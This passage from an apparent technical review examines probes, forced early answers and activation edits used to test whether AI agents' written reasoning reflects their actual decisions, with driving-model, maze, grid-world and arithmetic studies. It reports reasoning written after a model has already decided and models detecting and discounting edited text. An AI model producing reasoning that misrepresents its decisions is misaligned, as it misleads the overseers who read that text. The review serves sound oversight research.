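They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting two conditions that earlier work proposed as safeguards. Roughly, the first requires the unlabelled part to contain the relevant information that the concepts omit, and the second requires each concept's information to stay in its own score. Neither condition controls how the next layer responds to a new combination of values.

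They also measured the harm in models that identify 200 bird species from 50 named features and an unlabelled vector. They corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders. In models whose training rewarded good predictions once every feature was correct, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state that was worse than making no corrections. Adding a penalty for each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%.

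The harm was small on average, and identifying birds in photographs is very different from driving. But the harm tended to be greater when the named features left out more of the relevant information, and a planner with a short list of concepts leaves out much of it.

This also affects how to interpret a concept override. If raising "Close to cyclist" makes a planner swerve, the score has an influence, but the swerve may be a reaction to a combination of scores that never occurs in normal driving. As with edited text, the replacement scores should be ones the agent might have produced. The tester can take them from a real scene with a cyclist, and should change related concepts together.

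### Explanations fitted afterwards

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, used graphs to explain manoeuvres after they happened. They turned 2,131 real scenes from the nuScenes dataset into graphs of road users' distances, positions and movements, then trained models to link the graphs to the car's recorded manoeuvres. To explain a manoeuvre, they identified its most likely cause among the objects in the scene, according to a model, and ranked the graph's features by their influence on the model's output.

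The researchers kept 100 tree-based models and 32 graph neural networks, each performing within 5% of the best model of its kind, and compared their rankings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The tree-based models scored 0.32 and the graph networks 0.07, while 32 random rankings would average about 0.03. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.40 and 0.14, when the models picked the object that people had labelled as relevant.

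These figures overstate the disagreement, because each ranking contains more than 40 features and the order of those that barely matter is mostly noise. The tree-based models agreed much better on which features mattered most, scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graph networks agreed less even on those features, except for the single most influential one.

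Each ranking may still describe its own model correctly, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. But the disagreement means we can't choose between the explanations by accuracy alone. None of these models drove the car, so even a correct explanation of one may not explain how the car drove.

If the system that drove is available to test, an investigator can still use such a graph as a hypothesis. The investigator can recreate the scene in a simulator, remove the object the graph identifies, and let the system plan again. If several equally accurate models identify different objects, those are the ones to remove first.

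## Decoding what the agent represents and when it decides

A graph fitted to a car's recorded manoeuvres comes from a different model than the one that drove the car. A tester with access to the driving network can search its internal activations for a representation of the street and compare it with the text. The same method can show roughly when the network selects an action, which limits how much of the text could have influenced that action.

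### How a probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a driving model registers pedestrians. The tester runs it on several thousand street scenes and saves the activations at one layer and one position in the sequence. Each saved vector h gets a label, 1 if the scene contained a pedestrian and 0 if it did not. The tester trains a probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind is linear:

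probability of a pedestrian = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the driving model. A more flexible probe replaces the formula with a small neural network.

Many probes together can decode a whole scene graph. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes for each of the 33 layers of OpenVLA, a robot-arm model. The probes' targets included 224 facts about objects, such as whether one object is on, inside or to the left of another.

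### Comparing three pictures

The tester can now compare the true state of the street, the state decoded from the network, and the state in the text. For a street with a pedestrian there are four possible results:

| Decoded | Stated | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | The agent registered the pedestrian and reported it |
| Pedestrian | Clear | The information entered the network but did not reach the text |
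| Clear | Clear | The agent missed the pedestrian, and the text reflects that error |
| Clear | Pedestrian | The probe failed, or the text drew on activations that the probe did not read |

These results help an engineer find where an error began and choose a repair, although none of them shows what the car acted on. Better cameras might fix a missed pedestrian, but they would not help a model that had detected the pedestrian but written "clear".

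*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) found something like the second result in two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The scenes showed cubes, spheres and other simple shapes on a flat floor, and the stated picture was the model's drawing of a map of the scene from above. A linear probe recovered where each object stood, but the models' maps flattened the scene, keeping only 25% and 31% of its true depth relative to its width.

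The probe did about as well as a decoder that used exact measurements of the image. The activations may therefore have held only the flat image, in which case the probe itself learned to convert image positions to floor positions.

### When the probe does the work

Suppose an agent's activations hold its own position on an open grid and the position of its goal, but nothing about its next move. A probe trained to predict that move can still be right nearly every time by subtracting one position from the other. The tester would wrongly conclude that the agent had already planned its move.

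A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the internal vectors of a language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as tag 17. ELMo knows nothing of these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They call this a *control task*, and they measure a probe by its *selectivity*:

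selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe's success is much better evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its score on the real ones.

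Control tasks have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, so it would not catch the probe that subtracts positions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Street scenes pose the same difficulty because they do not recur as words do. A tester can instead train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network or on the raw input, and count only what the trained network's activations add.

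### Decodable does not mean used

Belinkov's main objection, which applies even to a perfect probe, is that the network and the probe learned different tasks, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's finding to the network's output. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data where a certain property could not help with the task, and probes could still decode that property. A driving network might likewise encode the colour of parked vans without using it to steer.

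A failed probe is weak evidence too. The information may be absent, or the probe may have been too simple or badly trained.

### A maze decoded from a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also checked whether an agent's actions fit its decoded picture. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with one symbol per square. The model could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time towards a goal.

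The researchers saved the activations just before the model began its reasoning. Their probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A small neural network used as the probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and did best on the 11 by 11 mazes, at 75.7%. The maps were blurred, with several squares around the agent's true position marked as the agent. The probe's best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes.

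Part of that accuracy may come from the coordinates the probe receives rather than from the activations. In the mazes the paper prints, the outer ring is always wall, so coordinates alone could identify 40 of the 121 squares in an 11 by 11 maze. Arghal and colleagues report neither a control task for the map nor a score for a probe given only the coordinates.

The linear probe's score of only 39.1% doesn't show that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly, as they infer. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so it ranks squares by how wall-like they are, compared with open floor, in the same order for every maze, whatever the activations contain. It could not have produced a good map from any network. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fair test.

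They then worked out the shortest route on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Their appendix gives the reverse figure, which tempers this conclusion. In the largest mazes, judging moves by the decoded map instead of the real one changes roughly 13% of all moves from wrong to right and another 13% from right to wrong, so the decoded map predicts the model's moves no better than the real maze does. But the map's errors do not look random. About 60% of the moves that are wrong in the real maze are right on the decoded map, while only about 17% of the right moves become wrong. This is some evidence that the probe and the model make the same mistakes, though some positions may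 be hard for both.

When the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. The improvement is less impressive than it seems because allowing more candidates makes more moves count as right.

The model also may not use this map at all. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer changed none of 456 moves. Replacing them in all layers changed the move only at the text of the maze or just before the answer, not at the earlier positions where the probe had read its map. The maze stays in the prompt, so the model can compute its move from the original, and the blurred map may be a by-product.

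Reasoning also lowered the probes' accuracy on the map, from 75% before it to 60% after. A separate decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from about 42% to 66%, where guessing would score 25%. In this task, the model seems to have decided on its move mostly while it was writing.

### Did the decision come first?

A language model writes from left to right, so no word can influence the words before it. Alpamayo's sentence "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" puts the command first, so the words about the truck cannot have produced the word "left". They can still affect the path, which the model computes last.

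If the network's action was fixed before it wrote anything, the text cannot have produced the decision, however well it describes the street.

The oldest test for this is the forced early answer, one of the edits Lanham and colleagues tried. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked for an immediate answer, and checked whether it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. On the algebra problems, where the model depended most on its reasoning, the early answers matched poorly until the last two sentences.

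The accuracy gained from reasoning did not reliably predict how much the model depended on it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet early answers differed from final ones more often than on any other task except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also warn that reasoning written after the decision can still be faithful. A model could decide first and then give its real reasons.

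A probe trained to predict the final answer does the same job without interrupting the model.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. As a third measure, another language model followed the text and named the answer the text was leading to, or reported that it did not yet favour one. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

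On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text reader could predict the answer. On the hard questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers scored this difference by comparing how fast the accuracies rose as the text went on, with zero meaning that the probe and the text reader improved at the same rate.

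| Model and method | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the score is much lower on hard questions than on easy ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score on hard questions is still more than half the score on easy ones, so the claim that hard questions get genuine reasoning fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-OSS-120B.

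Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels to check that their real probe was not computing the answers itself. The random-label probe scored 28%, near chance, while the real probe averaged 88%. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, which assigned random tags to words that appeared again in the test, so a probe could memorise them. Random labels for one set of questions don't help a probe predict the labels for new questions, so this probe was bound to score near chance, however powerful it was. The forced answers are better support, because they need no trained probe and show the same pattern.

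They call text "performative" when it continues as if the matter were open after the model has become confident. In 215 of 522 easy responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Remarks that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", were less than half as frequent per step in those responses as in the others, so they carry some information about the model's internal state. It is unclear whether the remarks come before or after shifts in the probe's reading. In DeepSeek-R1, remarks on easy questions tended to follow a shift, while in GPT-OSS-120B they appeared to come first.

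### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence in that answer, pᵢ. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

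In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared in one jump. The timing of the jump depended mainly on the model. Gemma's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues contrast this with Boppana and colleagues' finding that difficulty matters. The two results may not conflict, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model was right without any reasoning. Those cases make it look as though the model decides its answers to easy questions before it starts reasoning.

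They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal" because cutting it off leaves the answer unchanged. A second experiment, on competition problems, partly supports this. In it, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text, either before or after the boundary.

| Numbers altered | Answer kept, altered before the boundary | Answer kept, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
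| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the first condition also removed everything after the boundary, while the second kept the whole text. When half the numbers were wrong in the text that supposedly had no effect, the answer changed in 28% of cases. Text may still influence a model that can do without it, as the edits to Alpamayo-1.5's text showed.

### Agents that choose actions

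All these questions have a single right answer, and Scalena and colleagues caution that agents may have no such boundary. The closest evidence for actions comes from Esakkiraja and colleagues, who probed tool calls in two small models on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe scored above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the text and then recovered. The probe's first and last predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

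A probe can score high early even if the model has not yet decided. In some of these tasks the prompt listed no tools, or none that fitted the request, and a probe that detected this could predict "no call" from the prompt alone. To rule this out, the tester would have to compare the probe with one that sees only the prompt. Even if the probe does detect a decision, agreement of just over 80% means the model could have changed its mind in nearly a fifth of cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in a grid world changed their preferred move six times on average before settling on one around the middle of the text.

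### Early answers that don't last

Asking a model for an answer before it finishes reasoning may produce an answer it had not yet reached. If it had already settled on one, the wording of the request should hardly matter. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, stopped two models at the same points in mathematics problems and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the text and 16% of the time in the final third.

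Repeating the question does not solve the problem. Of 1,500 runs of a small DeepSeek model, 736 gave the same answer several times in a row and later abandoned it. Of those 736 runs, 84.2% ended with the correct answer. Stopping them when the answers first agreed would often have kept a wrong answer that the model later corrected.

Probes can mislead in a similar way. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* compared two probes at points where a model was about to mention a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. The other, trained at the same points to read the final answer, was correct 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%. With a different model on ordinary exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned, which fits the early readings that Boppana and colleagues found on such questions.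 A tester can train both probes to find out which case applies.

When a model appears to commit to an answer also depends on how commitment is defined. Scalena and colleagues place it at the biggest jump in confidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) places it at the first point after which every forced answer is correct, and finds that on arithmetic problems this usually comes near the end. By that definition, a model that was right early, then wrong, then right again would count as committed only from the last change.

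Some revisions are easy to see. Boppana and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 working out what a line of Python code prints. The probe became 90% confident in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Someone who had stopped at step 37 would have wrongly dismissed the remaining reasoning as performative.

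Text late in the reasoning may also check a decision already made. A perfect check would change the answer only when the first one was wrong, so on most questions it would appear to have no effect. Mo and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing a model to keep reasoning after it tried to finish raised its accuracy on competition problems from 50% to 57%.

Testers could look for such checks by inserting a hazard late in the text. Suppose a driving model writes a long text and settles on a left turn early. The tester could add "a cyclist is passing on the left" near the end and recompute the path. If the car still turns, the late text was not working as a check, at least for that hazard. If the car waits, the early decision was provisional, even though every probe reading up to that point would have shown a left turn.

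## Editing the agent's internal activations

A probe can find a pedestrian in a driving network's activations even if the network never uses that information to drive. An *activation edit* tests whether the network uses it. The tester changes the activations partway through a run, leaves the images and text unchanged, and lets the network finish. If removing the pedestrian from the activations makes the car drive on, the information the probe found can affect the driving. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of choices made by language models, treats a probe and an edit together as a stronger test than either alone.

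### A board inside a network

The best-known success of this method uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. The trained model continued a list with a legal move 99.99% of the time. It did almost as well when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not just memorised games.

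A small neural network, used as a probe, could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained copy of the model. The researchers then edited the board that the probe had found:

1. Choose a position and one square, such as a white disc on E6.
2. Adjust the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe reads a black disc there.
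3. Let the next layer compute, adjust its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Judged against the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers could not have tested these boards by changing the model's input, because no list of moves leads to them.

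Li and colleagues repeated the edit at successive layers because, when they flipped a disc at only one layer, the next layer restored its original colour. Information from before the edit still reached that layer.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a simpler edit for the same model. Earlier linear probes, trained to label discs as black or white, had error rates above 20%. The paper showed that they failed because the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained with those labels was up to 99.6% accurate. Its weights gave a direction for each square, and adding that direction to the activations at every layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

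Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so a tester who relied on timing alone would wrongly conclude that the board came too late to matter. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of computing legal moves. If so, the edit shows that the board can control the moves, but not that it did so in the unedited run.

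Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the board and the player to move determine the legal moves. An agent choosing a good action has to consider its goal and plan as well as its situation.

### Steering, full swaps and partial swaps

Let h be the list of activations at one layer and one position, and let h_s be the list at the same place in a second run, called the source. Most activation edits take one of three forms:

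```
steering       h' = h + α d
full swap      h' = h_s
partial swap   h' = h + P Pᵀ (h_s − h)
```

In steering, d is the direction of the push and α is its strength. The direction may be a probe's weights or the average difference in activations between runs with and without a pedestrian. In a partial swap, the columns of P are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the formula copies only the part of the source that lies along them.

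Suppose h is (1, 4), h_s is (3, 2), and the first number records whether there is a pedestrian. A full swap gives (3, 2), while a partial swap along the first direction gives (3, 4). Steering along that direction with a strength of 10 gives (11, 4), a value that real streets may never produce.

A full swap needs no learned direction, but it can succeed without showing where the network represents the pedestrian. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls a set of activations a "complete cut" if everything that differs between the two runs must pass through it, as with all positions at one layer. Swapping a complete cut always has the same effect as swapping the whole input, so it's a good check that the procedure works.

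The maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues have a similar limitation. Replacing the model's activations at every layer of the maze text with those from a second maze changed its move, but this is much like showing the model the second maze. In 144 control swaps between mazes that called for the same move, the move stayed the same, so the copying itself did no damage.

### Edits that work too well

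Swapping part of a model's internal state can change its output more than swapping the whole state does. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, swapping along directions learned by a popular technique scored a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Researchers have taken such large effects as a sign that a method has isolated the relevant information especially well.

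Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a small change is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole change. If a full swap raises the log odds of braking by 2 and one direction raises them by 6, the rest of the state must lower them by 4. The technique found that direction because its training rewarded the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the reward, so that training aimed to match the effect of swapping the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared. A tester who reports a partial swap should therefore also report the full swap at the same place.

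A partial swap can even work through a connection that the network normally doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. Such a network could have three hidden units that hold (x, 0, x) for an input x, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit affects nothing and the second is always zero, so the output, x, comes entirely from the third.

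Suppose the tester swaps activations from a source run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run. The tester would wrongly conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the swap no longer changes the output.

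Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same size, and one random direction may not be enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of one type of story event by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at another. The direction taken from a probe had much larger effects, raising and lowering the rate as intended, so the result still holds, but a smaller effect might have been hard to distinguish from that of a random direction.

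### A key, a door and two measures of belief

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, by Okcu, Wang and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to connect an agent's picture of its situation with its choices. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in the maze study, in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, writes its reasoning, and moves one square. The data cover 200 attempts and 3,194 moves.

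The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door. In separate runs, they also asked the model questions such as whether the square to its left was a wall. The direct answers identified every neighbouring wall correctly in 15 situations, while probes for the same facts were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. As with the System One models described earlier, though, the answers may include information that the agent did not use when it acted.

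The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the agent wanted. They gave each state a value, assumed that the agent tends to move to states with higher values, and fitted the values to the agent's actual moves.

### Splitting regret in two

With beliefs and values in hand, they could calculate *regret*, the value that the agent's move loses compared with the best move. In the formulas below, V(s, a) is the value of making move a in state s, a* is the agent's actual move, and E averages over the states that the agent might be in, weighted by its decoded belief:

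```
expected regret                R + I
belief-action gap           R = max over a of E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a*)]
value of perfect information   I = E[max over a of V(s, a)] − max over a of E[V(s, a)]
```

Suppose the agent stands between a key on its left and a door on its right. Its decoded belief is 70% that it has no key and 30% that it already has one.

| Move | Value without the key | Value with the key | Average under the belief |
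|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 |

The agent goes right. It loses 0.8 if it has no key and nothing if it has one, so its expected regret is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Going left would have earned 0.26 more on average. This difference is R, the loss from acting against its own belief. If the agent had known for certain whether it had the key, it would have earned 1 every time, which is 0.30 more than the average of 0.70 from always going left. This second difference is I, the loss from being unsure.

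| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| R, belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| I, value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The "before" column uses moves the researchers made the model choose without reasoning. Reasoning reduced R. It also made the decoded beliefs less precise, with the position probe exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise idea of where it is.

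The fall in R is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because making a belief less certain can lower R by itself. If the belief in the example changes to 50% for each state while the values and the move stay the same, going right becomes the better choice, so R drops from 0.26 to 0 and I rises from 0.30 to 0.40. In the published averages, R fell and I rose too. The agent also may not have become less certain of its position. The information may have moved away from the last few words of the reasoning, where the probe was applied.

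The fitted values are another weak point, because they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, in situations not used for fitting and with four moves to choose from. The formula tends to count a wrong prediction as a gap between belief and action, even if the error comes from the values, so part of the fall in R may reflect a better fit. Recalculating R with the agent's true state, which the researchers know at every step, would at least remove the effect of the blurring.

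### Decisions that change while beliefs stay the same

To see when the agent settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose. In the median decision, the agent settled on its move 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly stated its choice in the reasoning, and it had nearly always settled on that choice earlier, typically about 520 tokens before stating it.

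They also repeated six factual questions throughout the reasoning, four about neighbouring walls and one each about the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times in these runs. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). When the preferred move changed from good to bad, all six answers often stayed correct.

This shows that corrections to the model's beliefs about these six facts don't explain most changes in its preferred move. But the grid is fully visible from the start and doesn't change while the model reasons, so the model has little reason to revise those beliefs. The task is mostly to find a route, and the model can revise its route without revising any belief about the walls beside it. Questions about the route, such as whether the door is reachable from the left, would better test the connection between beliefs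 and moves. The 2.1% would also be more informative alongside the rate for moments when the preferred move stayed the same.

### One sentence against many activations

The next experiments tested what could change the agent's move. At 240 points in the reasoning, the researchers added a sentence telling the model that, after another look at the grid, its second-choice move was correct, then made it choose immediately. The table covers the 201 cases where the suggestion differed from the move the agent had eventually made.

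| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the effect came from the suggestion.

The activation edits had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Steering towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Partial swaps of activations from another run never produced the intended move. Swapping all the activations in the 12-token window at the best layer produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases.

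The full swap changed the move in 25.0% of cases. The effect was specific, since about five in six of those changes were to the source's move, compared with about one in three expected from random changes. The exact rates are less reliable because they are consistent with very small samples, with 20.8% matching 5 of 24 and 3.6% matching 1 of 28. If the samples were that small, the test could have missed a modest effect of steering.

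### A suggestion is not a situation

The inserted sentence names a move and states no fact about the grid, so it does not test whether the agent acts on its picture of the situation. The model may just follow the last move that its text recommends. The commands that researchers inserted into driving models have the same problem. A better test would insert "I already have the key" when the agent does not have it. If the agent then headed for the door, the false statement would have changed its plan without naming a move.

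In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues came closer to such a test by combining the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which described the agent in a different situation. The model gave the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the decision that supplied the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. That part normally mostly describes the grid without recommending a move, so a description alone may have redirected the agent.

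But it's unclear why the first tenth of the reasoning should have a stronger effect with the wrong prompt. In ordinary runs, where the prompt and the text agree, the model gives its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during that first tenth. The 396 pairs may have contained unusually easy decisions. Repeating the test with every mention of a move removed from the borrowed text would show how much the description contributes.

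When the researchers told the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning, its move changed in only 5.8% of cases, so simple obedience doesn't fully explain its behavior either.

### What a failed edit means

Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the activations they edited play no part in the decision, because an edit can fail for several other reasons.

The tester may have edited the wrong information. The probe in this study measured how decided the model was, not which move it preferred or where it thought it was. Much of the probe's success may also have come from the length of the reasoning, which predicted decisiveness nearly as well (rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the probe).

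A place where a probe works well may also be a poor place to edit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including using the weights of a probe for correct answers, and none consistently changed the model's success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which directions changed what models did at places where standard decoders could not read the corresponding information. A more flexible probe recovered it in five of ten such cases, and no decoder worked in the other five. Choosing where to edit by probe accuracy alone could miss such places.

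Redundancy is an especially likely explanation for the key-and-door result. The edit changed 12 tokens at one layer, but the model could still read the grid and the hundreds of earlier words when it chose its move. Othello discs changed back after a single-layer edit for a similar reason. The inserted sentence also affected the model through its activations, but it edited far more of them because it added new ones at every layer. The comparison therefore does not show that text matters more than internal activations.

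Finally, an edit may create a combination of activations that the network never produces on its own, and the network may then break down or respond weakly. A tester can detect some of these problems with a positive control, which is an edit known to work at the same place. No steering direction known to work was available for this model.

None of the edits targeted the agent's beliefs about the grid. Whether the agent has the key would be an obvious belief to edit, because the probe decoded it perfectly before the agent reasoned, and it should determine whether the agent heads for the key or the door. The tester could take two situations that differ only in whether the agent has the key and swap that information between them at several layers. If the text and the move both changed, the agent's internal picture would influence both. If only the move changed, the agent would be acting on a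 picture that it did not state in its text.

### One sum, several verdicts

Even a careful edit can change how the model works. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) showed this by having the same GPT-OSS-20B model add pairs of three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", then adds 5. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. If the model calculates each step from the numbers it has just written, its next sum should be 641.

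The model wrote the changed sum in only 21.1% of 256 problems. By the usual standard, the written step seems to have little effect on what the model does, but other versions of the test gave very different results.

| Edit | Next sum follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Change the first 511 only | 9.4% |
| Change the second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Change the second 511 and subtract a "doubt" direction | 56.6% |
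| Change the second 511 and fix attention as in ordinary runs | 73.3% |
| Change both | 100% |

Attention determines how much information the model takes from each earlier position. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects an altered number and takes less information from it. They therefore recorded attention in unedited runs on other sums and imposed it on the edited runs. This raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number from 21.1% to 73.3%. Imposing attention from other edited runs gave only 14.7%, so fixing the attention was not enough to produce the increase. Subtracting the "doubt" direction, which came from earlier work on what makes models backtrack, also made the model follow the altered number more often, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect.

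The effect of the edit also depended on the layer. Swapping in the altered number's activations at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the changed sum, while swapping them in at earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum in place. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers detect the problem and the later ones work around it.

In the last row of the table, where both copies were changed, the model continued from 611 every time, even though the text then contained the incorrect sum "111 + 400 = 611". This suggests that the model responds more to a disagreement between the two copies than to the arithmetic error. When only one copy is changed, the model can use the other or work out the sum from the original question.

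The 73.3% and 100% figures are not grounds for dismissing the 21.1% figure, because imposed attention forces the model to read from places it might otherwise have read less, which could create a dependence that ordinary runs lack. The results do show that the written numbers can completely control the next sum, and that editing only one copy of them hides this.

The model's response also depends on how long it can keep reasoning. When Kang and colleagues let it finish its reasoning after an error, it openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of 60 examples (coincidentally the same figure as the attention result) and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. The key-and-door experiment required the model to move immediately after the inserted suggestion. With time to check the grid again, it might have rejected many of those suggestions.

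Changing one 511 is like deleting a pedestrian from a driving model's final justification but leaving the pedestrian in its scene description. The tests that rewrote only part of ORION's text did something similar, and may have understated the text's influence. A tester should change every mention of a fact at once, then compare the result with changing each mention alone. If the car responds only when all the mentions change, the text does affect its driving, but editing a single sentence would not have shown this.

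## When a language-model agent says it is being tested

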